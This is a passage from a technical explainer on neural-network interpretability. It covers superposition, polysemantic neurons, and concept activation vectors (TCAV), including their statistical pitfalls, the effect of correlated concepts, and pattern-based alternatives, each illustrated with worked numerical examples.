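Whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends on sparsity, meaning how rarely concepts occur. Suppose each concept is present with probability p, independently of the others, and all three matter equally. One alternative is to give concepts 1 and 2 a neuron each and ignore concept 3, again with b = 0. This causes a squared error of 1 whenever concept 3 is present, or p on average. The 120-degree arrangement causes no error when at most one concept is present, an error of 0.5 when two are, and an error of 3 when all three are. Its average error is

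3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

For p = 0.05, this is about 0.004, compared with 0.05 for dedicated neurons. For p = 0.5, it is about 0.56, compared with 0.5. So sharing neurons is much better for rare concepts and slightly worse for common ones.

The nonlinearity is just as important. Without ReLU, the network would reconstruct even the input (1, 0, 0) as (1, −0.5, −0.5). Elhage and colleagues explain that a purely linear network never benefits from representing more concepts than it has dimensions, because this interference always adds at least as much error as representing the extra concepts removes.

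They trained networks with two hidden neurons to represent five concepts. When concepts were rarely absent from the inputs, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so each concept produces a positive reading of about 0.31 along each neighbour. ReLU alone doesn't remove a positive reading, but a negative offset b can first push it below zero.

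A space with n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles can grow exponentially with n. A large layer can therefore represent far more concepts than it has neurons, with only slight interference between any two.

These results show that superposition is possible and when it is useful, but not how common it is. The researchers gave the toy networks a ready-made list of independent, sparse concepts, and they consider it very unclear which results generalise to real networks. Real classifiers such as ResNet50 and VGG16 therefore need to be measured separately.

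### From superposition to directions

The case for explaining directions often starts from superposition. Written out, it goes roughly like this:

1. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts.
2. They do so because a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons.
3. Each of these concepts has its own direction.
4. Researchers can find these directions.
5. So researchers should explain directions instead of neurons.

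Premise 1 depends on which concepts count as unrelated. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined GPT-2 neurons that detect particular words and found that 67.3% responded largely regardless of the word's sense, while only 0.1% were selective for one sense. A neuron that fires for both a river bank and a savings bank may simply detect the word "bank", even though it seems to mix two concepts if one counts meanings. According to the study, common measures of polysemanticity mistakenly classify many such neurons as polysemantic.

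Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, take this further. They define a concept as a set of inputs, so the set of inputs that activates a neuron is already a concept, and the neuron is polysemantic only relative to human vocabulary. They also cite Cammarata (2026), who argues that seemingly polysemantic neurons often detect a single coherent pattern. It is hard to imagine such a pattern for dog noses and metal poles, but there may be one we haven't thought of. Some evidence for premise 1 doesn't rely on casual inspection. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, measured whether the images that most activate a neuron split into distinct, nameable groups more clearly than chance would predict. They found such neurons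 in the image classifier ResNet-50, with higher scores in later layers.

Premise 2 is weaker, because polysemanticity can have other causes. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, point to noise. Dropout, a common training technique, randomly switches off a share D of the neurons in a layer. If a layer can carry an amount of information C and has no redundancy, about C(1 − D)ᴺ is left after N layers with dropout. With an error-correcting code, about C(1 − D) can survive all N layers. For D = 0.2 and five layers, that is 33% of C without error correction and 80% with it. Error correction requires spreading information over several neurons, which then overlap in what they represent, so a layer may have mixed neurons even if it has plenty of neurons for its concepts. Networks that Marshall and Kirchner trained with more dropout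 did generally have more redundant activations.

This objection weakens the case that a dictionary must have more elements than the layer has neurons. It is a weaker objection to using directions, because if there are no more concepts than neurons, the concepts can have directions at right angles to one another, which are easier to read than the crowded ones in the toy model.

Premise 3 is the most controversial. Elhage and colleagues give a good reason to expect models to represent concepts as directions. If a concept has a direction, a neuron in the next layer can pick it out in a single step, because the neuron computes a weighted sum. Elhage and colleagues regard other formats as possible but generally inefficient. However, in some language models the days of the week form a circle, which needs at least two dimensions.

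Even when a concept has a direction, its meaning may change with the size of the activations. The activations (3, 4) from earlier have a reading of 5 along (0.6, 0.8). If a neuron in the next layer subtracts 6 from this reading before applying ReLU, it stays at 0. Doubling the activations to (6, 8) keeps their direction but raises the reading to 10, so the neuron's activation becomes 4. Scaling one layer's activations can therefore change the direction of the next layer's. When Black and colleagues scaled up the activations for a picture of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah. They note that neighbouring categories are often related in this way, which suggests that the direction still determines much of the meaning.

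Black and colleagues propose a different unit, the polytope, which is a region of activation space in which the same later neurons are switched on. Within one polytope, the rest of the network acts as a single linear function plus an offset, so they expect a direction there to keep its meaning when scaled, though it might mean something else in another polytope. Polytopes accurately describe how a ReLU network divides the space, but their number grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Black and colleagues admit that polytopes are much harder to reason about than directions and will have to help researchers predict more to be worth the trouble.

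Zhang and colleagues study the elements of sparse autoencoders and work out when a concept needs a region with several boundaries. In the ReLU version, each element is active on one side of a flat boundary, so a single element can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary can separate all the concept's examples from everything else. This is impossible for a concept surrounded by others. Several elements together can still isolate such a concept, provided that no other inputs lie between its examples.

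In a synthetic test with a surrounded concept, the best single element reached an F1 score of 0.405, while seven elements that all had to be active reached 0.887. (F1 is 1 when a detector has no misses and no false alarms.) For photographs of tench, a kind of fish, using five elements raised the score from 0.446 to 0.768. But the need for several elements also depends on the autoencoder. A Top-K version keeps only the k highest-scoring elements for each input, and for 12 of 15 concepts, the best result across both versions came from a single Top-K element. Competition between elements can give one element a more complicated region than a direction and a threshold would suggest.

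The same work casts doubt on premise 4, because it suggests that a learned direction can be as hard to name as a neuron. Zhang and colleagues tested 36 sparse autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-2B on a simple concept, the first letter of a token. For each letter, they took the most specific element that was active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. The element closely matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The one for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and such elements seemed to detect a letter near the start of a token.

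### Describing the neuron more fully

Even if premises 1 to 4 were all true, the conclusion wouldn't necessarily follow, because a researcher could keep the neuron as the unit of analysis and accept that its description has several parts.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, do this with weighted sums of concepts, for example

activation ≈ w₁ · P(dog | x) + w₂ · P(pet | x)

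where P(dog | x) is the estimated probability that image x contains a dog. A model trained on images and text can supply these probabilities. A search then selects up to ten concepts that together predict the neuron's activations over their entire range.

Studying only a neuron's strongest activations can miss most of its effect. Setting each neuron in ResNet-50 to zero in turn showed that the 15 images that activated it most accounted for only 0.26% of its total effect on the network's accuracy and loss. The top 100 images accounted for 1.5%, and the top tenth of all images for 31%. One neuron, for example, responds most strongly to snowmobiles, skis and sleds and more weakly to dog-like animals, but earlier methods described only its response to snow.

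On new images, the weighted sums predicted ResNet-50's activations with an average correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. A correlation of 0.38 corresponds to only about 14% of the variance. A harder test replaces the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measures how well the network's loss is preserved. A perfect prediction would score 1, and always using the neuron's average would score 0. The weighted sums scored 0.07 and the earlier methods about 0.02 at best, so longer descriptions are an improvement but still leave out most of what the neuron contributes.

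*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) divides a neuron's activations into five ranges and describes each separately. Each description is a logical formula of three concepts, such as "black OR blue OR sky", chosen to best overlap the regions where the activations fall in that range. One neuron in ResNet18 responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. Another recognised streets, in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose.

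The average overlap (IoU) was 0.15, compared with 0.08 for formulas that describe only the top activations. But much of this gain is not evidence of learned concepts. The score was 0.27 in the lowest activation range, where 93% of the formulas were of a kind that the algorithm also produces for untrained networks, often just lists of colours. In the highest range, it was only 0.09.

Neurons also look more mixed when their full range of activations is considered. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons and judged about 85% of them polysemantic over the full range, whereas earlier work had found 31% when considering only the highest activations. They warn that these judgements are subjective. Their criterion was also strict, since a neuron counted as polysemantic unless the descriptions of all five activation ranges were related. Oikarinen and Weng object that five formulas of three concepts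 each are hard to understand, and consider their own weighted sums much simpler.

Researchers have applied similar ideas to language models. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several cooperating language-model agents to split a neuron's behaviour into separate descriptions. The pieces of text that activated one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B formed several well-separated groups. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that different concepts often produce different ranges of activation in the same neuron, with little overlap. It proposes interpreting and modifying these ranges instead of whole neurons.

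In the toy model, the columns of W are the concepts' directions, and the rows are linear explanations of the neurons. For example, neuron 1 is "concept 1, minus half of concept 2, minus half of concept 3". All the rows together therefore contain the same information as all the columns. But a single neuron, however well described, may not be enough to identify a concept. Neuron 1 has an activation of −0.5 both when only concept 2 is present and when only concept 3 is, so no division of its activations into ranges could tell them apart. Distinguishing them also requires neuron 2's activation.

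## Concept vectors learned from labelled examples: TCAV

Net2Vec found combinations of neurons that detect a concept, but it couldn't show whether the rest of the network uses them. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) is meant to measure this. A user collects pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and a classifier trained on them gives a direction for that concept. The TCAV score for a class, such as zebras, is the share of zebra pictures for which a small step in that direction would raise the network's zebra score.

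Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, start from a mismatch between networks and people. A network's state is a point in a vector space Eₘ, whose axes are pixels or neurons. People describe the same picture in a different space Eₕ, whose axes are concepts such as "striped" or "curly". An interpretation is then a translation

g: Eₘ → Eₕ

and the simplest kind is linear, in which each concept corresponds to a weighted sum of activations, and so to one direction. Kim and colleagues don't expect the translation to be perfect. It may leave some of the network's behaviour unexplained, and it can't cover every human concept.

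Nobody has a complete list of the axes of Eₕ, so Kim and colleagues let the user define each concept with examples. To test "curly", a user could collect pictures of hairstyles and textures. The concept doesn't have to be one of the network's classes or training labels, and the network doesn't have to be retrained. Saliency maps don't let the user choose a concept, and they explain only one picture at a time. If a cat's ears are bright in one map and dim in another, the user still has to work out how much ears matter for cats in general.

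### From pictures to a score

To test whether stripes influence a network's zebra predictions, a user collects a set of pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network, and records the activations of one layer. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.

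For a convolutional layer, Kim and colleagues use the activations at every position without averaging them. Their CAV therefore has a weight for each cell of the cube described earlier, rather than one for each channel, so the same channel can have different weights on the left and right sides of a picture.

The next step is to check how the class score responds to the CAV. Let f(x) be the layer's activations for picture x, and let h be the rest of the network, which computes the zebra logit (the score before the network converts it into a probability). The sensitivity of the logit to stripes is the directional derivative

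S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where v is the CAV and ∇h is the gradient, a list of the rates at which the logit changes with each activation. In the earlier two-neuron example, the gradient of the zebra score was (2, −1). If the CAV for stripes is (0.6, 0.8), then S(x) = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. A small step towards stripes would raise the zebra score.

S(x) estimates the effect of adding slightly more stripes, so it doesn't depend directly on how much of the concept the picture already contains. The attribution calculated earlier for the same direction estimated how much the existing stripes contributed, so it also multiplied by the activation along that direction and came to 2.

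The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures with a positive derivative. If four zebra pictures have derivatives of 0.9, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4, three of the four are positive and the score is 0.75. The score is a single number for the whole class, so it is easy to compare across concepts.

However, keeping only the signs ignores the sizes of the derivatives. Derivatives of 0.01, 0.01, −5 and 0.01 also give a score of 0.75, but their average is about −1.24, compared with 0.35 for the first four. A high score means that the concept has a consistent effect, which may be tiny. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that one could use a measure that accounts for size. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) add in *α-TCAV* that zero and negative derivatives count the same, so a score of 0 could mean either that a concept always counts against the class or that it has no effect.

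### Is the direction meaningful?

A classifier will produce a normal for any two sets of pictures, even if both sets are random, and that direction can easily get a high score. If the gradients for most zebra pictures point roughly the same way, many arbitrary directions will have positive derivatives for nearly all of them. But reversing a direction reverses every sign, so a direction with a score of 0.9 has an opposite with a score of 0.1 (if no derivative is exactly zero). Over many random directions, the scores should average about 0.5.

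Kim and colleagues train the CAV for each concept repeatedly, typically 500 times, with a different batch of random pictures each time, and use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. They also tighten the significance threshold because they test more than one hypothesis. In one layer of GoogLeNet, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but its CAVs failed this test. Among the concepts that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important for zebras.

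The test helps guard against results that depend on a particular choice of random pictures, but it is easy to pass. Suppose the average score over 500 runs is 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error is 0.1 / √500, or about 0.0045, so the average is more than four standard errors from 0.5. This is highly significant, even though a score of 0.52 suggests hardly any consistent influence. Repeating the training with new random pictures also doesn't test the choice of concept pictures. *ICON decomposition (2026)*, a paper on checking networks for shortcuts, notes that small changes to those examples can shift scores substantially.

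Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, show that the variance of a CAV falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. They confirmed this for images, text, tables and models that combine images with text. But in most of their experiments, the variance of the TCAV score hardly fell as N grew. They attribute this to pictures whose derivatives are close to zero. If a picture's true derivative is exactly zero, its estimated derivative will be positive about half the time, however precise the estimate, so the picture's contribution to the score stays random.

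For a stable direction, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using as many random examples as possible in a single run, and computing the CAV as the difference between the average activations of the concept examples and the random examples, which is much faster than training a classifier. For a stable score, they recommend dividing the random examples among several runs and averaging the results.

Schnoor and colleagues dispute the advice to divide the examples into sets. Suppose that, with all the examples in one run, a picture's derivative is two standard deviations above zero. Its estimated sign is then right about 98% of the time. Splitting the examples into ten sets makes each CAV's estimate noisier by a factor of √10, so the sign is right only about 74% of the time. Averaging the ten TCAV scores gives a steadier result, but one closer to 0.5 than the score from a single run with all the examples.

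They propose training one CAV on everything and replacing the yes-or-no vote with a soft one,

vote(x) = Φ(S(x) / τ(x))

where τ(x) is the standard deviation of the estimated derivative and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Under their assumptions, this is the probability that the true derivative is positive. If τ is 0.2 for all four zebra pictures, the votes are about 1.00, 0.84, 0.31 and 0.98, and the score is 0.78. The picture with a derivative of −0.1 now counts as uncertain instead of as a clear no.

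The soft vote reduces the problem with borderline pictures but doesn't eliminate it. In their model, the soft vote for a truly neutral picture is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it has a third of the variance of a coin flip but never settles at 0.5. It also doesn't recover the size of an effect, because with enough examples τ becomes so small that even a tiny positive derivative gets a vote near 1.

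### Comparing related concepts

Related concepts often have similar CAVs. A CAV for brown hair and one for black hair, each trained against random pictures, will probably both point partly towards hair in general. Kim and colleagues therefore also use relative CAVs, where the classifier separates two concepts from each other and the direction measures which of them a picture is more like. With more than two concepts, the negative set can contain all the alternatives. For example, a classifier can separate stripes from a mixture of dots and meshes.

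This changes what the score means. A relative score of 0.9 for brown hair over black hair means that a small step away from black and towards brown would raise the class logit for 90% of the pictures. It doesn't mean that hair matters much, or that brown hair would score highly against random pictures. With only two concepts, the CAV for black over brown points in the opposite direction, so its score doesn't independently confirm the first. Many of the results below come from relative CAVs.

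### What the experiments found

Kim and colleagues first checked whether each CAV represented the concept it was named after. They sorted pictures by cosine similarity to a CAV trained on different pictures. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes. When they sorted pictures of neckties by a CAV for "model women", the top three showed women wearing neckties. The results are plausible, but they also show that a CAV picks up whatever tends to accompany the concept in its example pictures, so the "CEO" direction seems to partly represent suits.

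They then applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, another image classifier, using concepts that were not among the networks' classes. As expected, red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Other results suggested bias. The concept "female" strongly influenced the class "apron", and the concept for one racial group strongly influenced "ping-pong ball". With just 30 pictures per concept from an image search, TCAV identified arms as more important for dumbbells than the other concepts tested. Earlier researchers had noticed arms in synthetic images of dumbbells, and TCAV quantified this association.

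Agreement with intuition is weak evidence, because nobody knows independently what these networks use. Kim and colleagues therefore built a test with an approximate ground truth. They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption on each. They trained four networks, each with a different probability that a caption would be replaced with a random word. A network could learn to use the picture, the caption, or both. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions. A network whose accuracy stayed high must have been using the picture.

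For each class, Kim et al. made one CAV from the pictures and one from captions surrounded by randomly shuffled pixels. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the TCAV scores showed the same pattern. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture as the captions became less reliable, and the TCAV score for the picture concept rose along with accuracy on uncaptioned pictures.

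This is the best evidence in the paper that TCAV measures what a network uses. It is still an easy case, with four networks and two concepts that look nothing alike. A network that could rely on either of two correlated properties of an animal would be harder to test, and closer to how the method is used in practice.

Kim and colleagues also asked 50 online workers to answer the same question using saliency maps. Each worker judged one network, trained with either fully reliable or fully random captions, in six tasks that covered three classes and two kinds of saliency map. In each task, the worker saw four pictures with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. The workers' ratings identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Workers were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they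 were right.

The study shows that these maps were poor at answering this question. It doesn't show that TCAV helps people understand networks better, because no participants received TCAV scores. The task also suits TCAV because TCAV starts with the two concepts already named.

The last application was a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina on a scale from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). For level 4, TCAV gave high scores to concepts that doctors use to diagnose that level and a low score to an unrelated concept. For level 1, it gave a relatively high score to a kind of aneurysm that indicates a more severe grade. This may explain why the network often graded level 1 cases as level 2. A doctor who saw the results wanted to tell the network to give these aneurysms less weight at level 1, but Kim and colleagues didn't test whether reducing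 the network's sensitivity to them would correct the error.

### A test of one concept, not an inventory

In TCAV, the classifier's accuracy on new pictures indicates whether the layer contains information about the concept, and the derivatives indicate whether the class score changes when the activations move slightly in the concept's direction. A layer might separate indoor from outdoor pictures perfectly even though moving in that direction doesn't change the zebra score.

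TCAV can only test concepts that the user has thought of. If a network recognises zebras partly by the grass around them, and nobody collects pictures of grass, TCAV won't reveal this. High scores for stripes, hooves and manes wouldn't rule out a reliance on grass, because TCAV scores are not shares of a total. All three concepts could score 1 and still account for little of what the network does. TCAV may be enough for a doctor with a particular suspicion, but someone who wants to know what a layer has learned needs a way to find concepts that nobody has named. Kim and colleagues left that to future work. CRAFT later found concepts automatically and ranked them by Sobol importance instead of TCAV scores.

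A low score is also ambiguous, because the network might not use the concept or the examples might have produced a poor direction. Some concepts, like the surrounded concept in the earlier synthetic test, have no good linear direction. Concept Activation Regions, an extension that Wenkmann and Garreau also tested, allow for this by learning a curved boundary. However, their computing time grew with the square of the number of random examples, while for CAVs it grew linearly.

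### Layers, correlated concepts and position

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) investigated three ways a CAV's meaning can differ from its label in *Explaining Explainability*. Much of their evidence comes from Elements, a dataset of simple synthetic shapes for which they controlled the colours, textures, positions and class definitions.

CAVs for the same concept can disagree between layers. Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs consistent if adding one to the earlier layer always has the same effect as adding the other to the later layer:

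f(a₁ + v₁) = a₂ + v₂

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two layers' activations for the same input, v₁ and v₂ are the CAVs, and f is the part of the network between the layers. A nonlinearity can make this condition impossible to meet. For example, the neuron from the earlier discussion of polytopes subtracts 6 from the reading along (0.6, 0.8) and then applies ReLU. Adding (0.6, 0.8) to the activations (3, 4) raises the reading from 5 to 6 and leaves the neuron's activation at 0. Adding it to (6, 8) raises the reading from 10 to 11 and the neuron's activation from 4 to 5, so no fixed vector in the next layer can match both changes.

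In ResNet-50, Nicolson and colleagues couldn't find a consistent pair of vectors for stripes, even when they optimised the later one for consistency, though ordinary CAVs were more consistent than random ones. TCAV scores also differed between layers. In Elements, the scores for the class "solid red squares" suggested that crosses had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, although classifiers could recognise the shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer. In ResNet-50, scores from the penultimate layer tested suggested that stripes made the classes "tiger" and "leopard" more likely, while scores from earlier layers suggested no sensitivity to stripes.

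This complicates Kim and colleagues' finding that textures influenced predictions in earlier layers, while the influence of race grew towards the output. They took this pattern as evidence of where in the network concepts matter. Nicolson and colleagues speculate that CAVs in different layers capture different components of a concept. If so, a change in the score between layers may partly reflect a change in what the CAV represents.

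Correlated concepts cause a more serious problem. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Elements. In the first, all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally likely. In the second, only triangles were red, but they could also be other colours. In the third, red and triangles always occurred together. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, they were nearly the same.

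Even the small similarity was enough to make a TCAV score misleading. The class "striped triangles" depended only on texture and shape, but "red" also had a high TCAV score for it in the version where only triangles were red. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures containing striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues think it probably didn't use red. This accuracy shows that red wasn't necessary, but the network might still have given it some weight, since every red shape in its training data was a triangle.

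Keeping only the derivative's sign can make such a mistake much worse. Suppose neuron 1 responds to triangles, neuron 2 responds to red, and the class logit depends only on neuron 1, with gradient (1, 0). The logit's derivative along a CAV for red of (0, 1) would be 0 for every picture. If most of the red examples are triangles, the CAV may tilt slightly, to (0.28, 0.96). The derivative is then 0.28 for every picture, and the TCAV score rises from 0 to 1.

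The remaining problem is that a CAV can encode a concept's position as well as the concept itself. A CAV has separate weights for each position, so example pictures with stripes only on the left can produce a CAV for "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues detect this by rearranging the CAV into the layer's original grid and calculating the length of the vector of channel weights at each position. Positions with lengths near zero contribute almost nothing to the score.

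CAVs for a concept in a particular location can also test whether a network has learned to use position. For the class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for stripes or triangles on the left had high scores, while scores for CAVs on the right often didn't differ significantly from those of random CAVs. The network had therefore learned that position mattered, which an ordinary CAV for "striped" wouldn't have shown.

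Based on these results, they recommend training CAVs in several layers, comparing the CAVs of related concepts, and mapping each CAV's weights by position. In a case study on melanoma, they found that correlated concepts made the explanations uninterpretable, and that the choice of negative examples could substantially change a CAV's meaning. These checks are good at revealing problems but can't always fix them. If CAVs from two layers give different results, the checks don't show which one to believe. If red and triangles always occur together, separating them requires pictures of red squares, which are unlike anything the network saw in training.

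### How researchers use CAVs now

Some later work keeps the CAV but replaces the TCAV score. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors (2026)* uses CAVs to look for bias in systems that grade the speech of second-language learners. These systems predict a number rather than a class, so the analysis measures how the CAV aligns with the gradient of the predicted grade. It also scales the CAV by the average length of the activation vectors, so that the size of the effect, which the TCAV score discards, can be compared across layers and models.

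In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans (2026)*, the concept is a confounder, a property that a network may use as a shortcut in place of the right evidence. CAVs suit this use because the researcher already suspects a specific property. Correlation remains a problem, since a shortcut is by definition correlated with something else. *ICON decomposition* argues that a concept's score absorbs the contributions of correlated concepts, and therefore audits concepts jointly.

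*ConEx* (2026) uses CAVs to make saliency maps for individual concepts, so each map shows which concept is relevant and where. It finds class-specific concepts automatically and computes each CAV as a difference between average activations instead of training a classifier. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) give another reason to avoid the classifier: the normal to its decision boundary can differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations.

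## Directions that detect a concept and directions that produce it

"The direction of a concept" can refer to two vectors. The dot product w · a of the detecting direction w and the activation vector a measures how strongly the concept is present. The producing direction p is the change in the activations when the concept appears in the input. TCAV takes w from a classifier and uses it to estimate what would happen if the concept became stronger, but that effect depends on p.

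Within a neuron's own layer, the vector that detects its activation and the vector that produces it lie on the same axis. In a layer of two neurons, the dot product of the activations with (1, 0) gives the value of neuron 1, and raising neuron 1 by one unit changes the activations by (1, 0). Researchers who study neurons can therefore ignore the distinction, as long as their claims are about the neurons themselves and not about the concepts they detect.

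### A worked example

Suppose that stripes affect two neurons equally, while an unrelated signal, say brightness, affects only neuron 2:

a = s(1, 1) + t(0, 1) = (s, s + t)

Here s is the strength of the stripes and t is the brightness. Neuron 1 equals s, so w = (1, 0) reads the stripes exactly. But one more unit of stripes raises both neurons, so p = (1, 1). (These vectors keep their natural lengths, so that adding p raises the reading by exactly 1.)

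The detecting direction w has to be at a right angle to (0, 1), because otherwise brightness would change the reading. This means w depends on what else the layer represents. If brightness affected only neuron 1 instead, w would have to be (0, 1), although the producing direction p would still be (1, 1).

Suppose the network's logit for some class equals t, which the network computes by subtracting neuron 1 from neuron 2. The gradient is then (−1, 1). The derivative along w is −1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = −1, which wrongly suggests that stripes lower the logit in every picture. The derivative along p is −1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 0, which matches the fact that stripes have no effect on the logit.

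Someone studying neurons could make the same mistake. Neuron 1 detects stripes perfectly, and raising it alone lowers the logit. But this doesn't show that stripes lower the logit, because stripes never raise neuron 1 alone.

If w is known, p can be estimated from data. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, who call w the decoding direction and p the encoding direction, use a formula from earlier work on brain imaging:

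p = Cov(a) w / Var(w · a)

Cov(a) is the covariance matrix of the activations. Each entry of p is the slope from regressing the corresponding neuron's activation on the reading w · a. If s and t are independent and each has variance 1, neuron 1 has variance 1, neuron 2 has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. The rows of Cov(a) are then (1, 1) and (1, 2), so Cov(a) w = (1, 1). The variance of the reading is 1, so the formula gives p = (1, 1), as it should.

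### Why a good classifier points elsewhere

A classifier can improve its accuracy by cancelling signals that have nothing to do with the concept, which Pahde and colleagues call distractors. In one of their toy models, the concept shifts the activations by (1, 0). Every direction has some noise with variance σ², and a distractor with variance 1 adds further noise along a line at angle τ to the second axis. They prove that the classifier prefers weights proportional to

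(1, −sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ))

For τ = 45° and σ² = 0.1, this is about (1, −0.83), 40 degrees away from the concept's direction. The average readings with and without the concept still differ by 1, but the variance of the readings falls from 0.6 to about 0.18. The classifier detects the concept better because it points away from the direction in which the concept moves the activations.

Differences in scale cause a similar problem. Multiplying neuron 1's activations by 10 also multiplies the concept's effect on that neuron by 10. But Pahde and colleagues show that, in logistic regression without a penalty on large weights, the classifier's weight for the neuron shrinks to a tenth of its size, which leaves the classifier's outputs unchanged. They note that people rarely normalise activations before training CAVs.

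Their alternative, the pattern-based CAV, reverses the regression. Instead of predicting the concept label from the activations, it predicts each neuron's activation from the label. With labels of 1 and 0, the solution is

p = (average activations with the concept) − (average activations without it)

This is the difference of averages that Wenkmann and Garreau recommended for its stability. Distractors that are independent of the concept average out, and the calculation has no settings to tune.

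### What pattern-based CAVs improve

To test both kinds of CAV, Pahde and colleagues made pairs of images with and without a concept, and took the difference in activations within each pair as the true direction. They inserted timestamps into photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and changed parts of synthetic birds from the FunnyBirds dataset. Pattern-based CAVs were closer to the true direction on all three datasets, in all 13 convolutional layers of the classifier VGG16, but classifier CAVs better separated images with the concept from images without it.

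This result partly follows from the definition, since the "true direction" here is the producing direction. A more informative test is whether the new CAVs give better answers in use. For FunnyBirds, the researchers defined each of ten classes by a single part, such as a particular beak, and randomised all the other parts, so an accurate network has to use the defining part. The TCAV score for that part should therefore be far from 0.5. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, pattern-based CAVs gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while classifier CAVs gave scores closer to 0.5, even though most of the classifiers were over 90% accurate on new images. In ResNet18, all methods reached the maximum distance. This measure ignores the sign of the influence, so a CAV pointing in exactly the wrong direction would also get a perfect result.

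In a more practical test, the researchers tried to remove a shortcut. They added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma pictures in the training data, which encouraged the networks to treat a timestamp as a sign of melanoma. They then fine-tuned the networks with a penalty on the squared derivative of the output along the CAV, which should make the networks less sensitive to timestamps. The table gives the networks' accuracy when every test picture has a timestamp.

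| Network | Uncorrected | Best classifier CAV | Pattern-based CAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 28% | 37% | 69% |
| ResNet50 | 51% | 69% | 71% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55% | 67% | 72% |
| Vision Transformer | 67% | 72% | 73% |

VGG16 improved greatly, while its accuracy on pictures without timestamps fell by only two percentage points. In the other networks, a well-chosen classifier did almost as well as the pattern-based CAV. With real band-aids in the skin pictures instead of inserted timestamps, VGG16 reached 79% with the pattern-based CAV and 78% with the best classifier CAV. For brightness in the Vision Transformer, logistic regression reached 62% and the pattern-based CAV reached 61%.

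Pahde and colleagues expect classifier CAVs to work better than pattern-based CAVs for deciding whether a picture contains a concept.

### A concept the network doesn't use

The stripes in the worked example are easy to detect but irrelevant to the logit. Pahde and colleagues built a similar case, in which a linear model has the gradient (1, −1) and the concept's direction is (1, 1). The derivative along the pattern-based CAV was 0 at every distractor angle, while the derivative along the classifier CAV varied with the angle. According to the formula above, the classifier CAV's derivative changes sign when the distractor leans the other way, so unrelated noise can make an unused concept look helpful or harmful.

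TCAV's significance test does little to guard against distractors. If the same distractor is present in every training run, it will tilt the CAV the same way each time, and the false influence will look consistent enough to pass the test.

A single TCAV score computed with a producing direction still has the earlier problem with derivatives close to zero. In a linear model, the derivative is the same for every picture, so a slight error in p makes the score 1 or 0, and only an average over many CAVs would be near 0.5. The size of the derivative is more informative here because it would be close to zero for each CAV.

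### Correlated concepts

Estimates of p rely on the concept being independent of everything else in the layer. Suppose stripes and brightness in the worked example have a correlation of 0.5. The direction (1, 0) still detects stripes perfectly, but Cov(a) w is now (1, 1.5), which mixes some of the effect of brightness into the estimate for stripes. The derivative of the logit along this estimate is −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, which again wrongly suggests that stripes influence the logit.

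Pattern-based CAVs can do worse than classifiers in such cases. One example is the earlier network whose logit depends only on the triangle neuron. If 60% of the red pictures and 30% of the others contain triangles, the difference of averages is (0.3, 1), and red again gets a TCAV score of 1. A classifier can separate the red pictures using only neuron 2, the red neuron. If it finds the direction (0, 1), the logit's derivative along that direction is correctly 0.

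The good results on FunnyBirds are not strong evidence about natural photographs, because randomising the other parts of each bird removes most correlations between concepts. Pahde and colleagues leave the separation of correlated concepts to future work. One method, which they use for their ground truth, is to compare the same picture with and without the concept, but this requires editing the concept without changing anything else.

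### Learning both directions without labels

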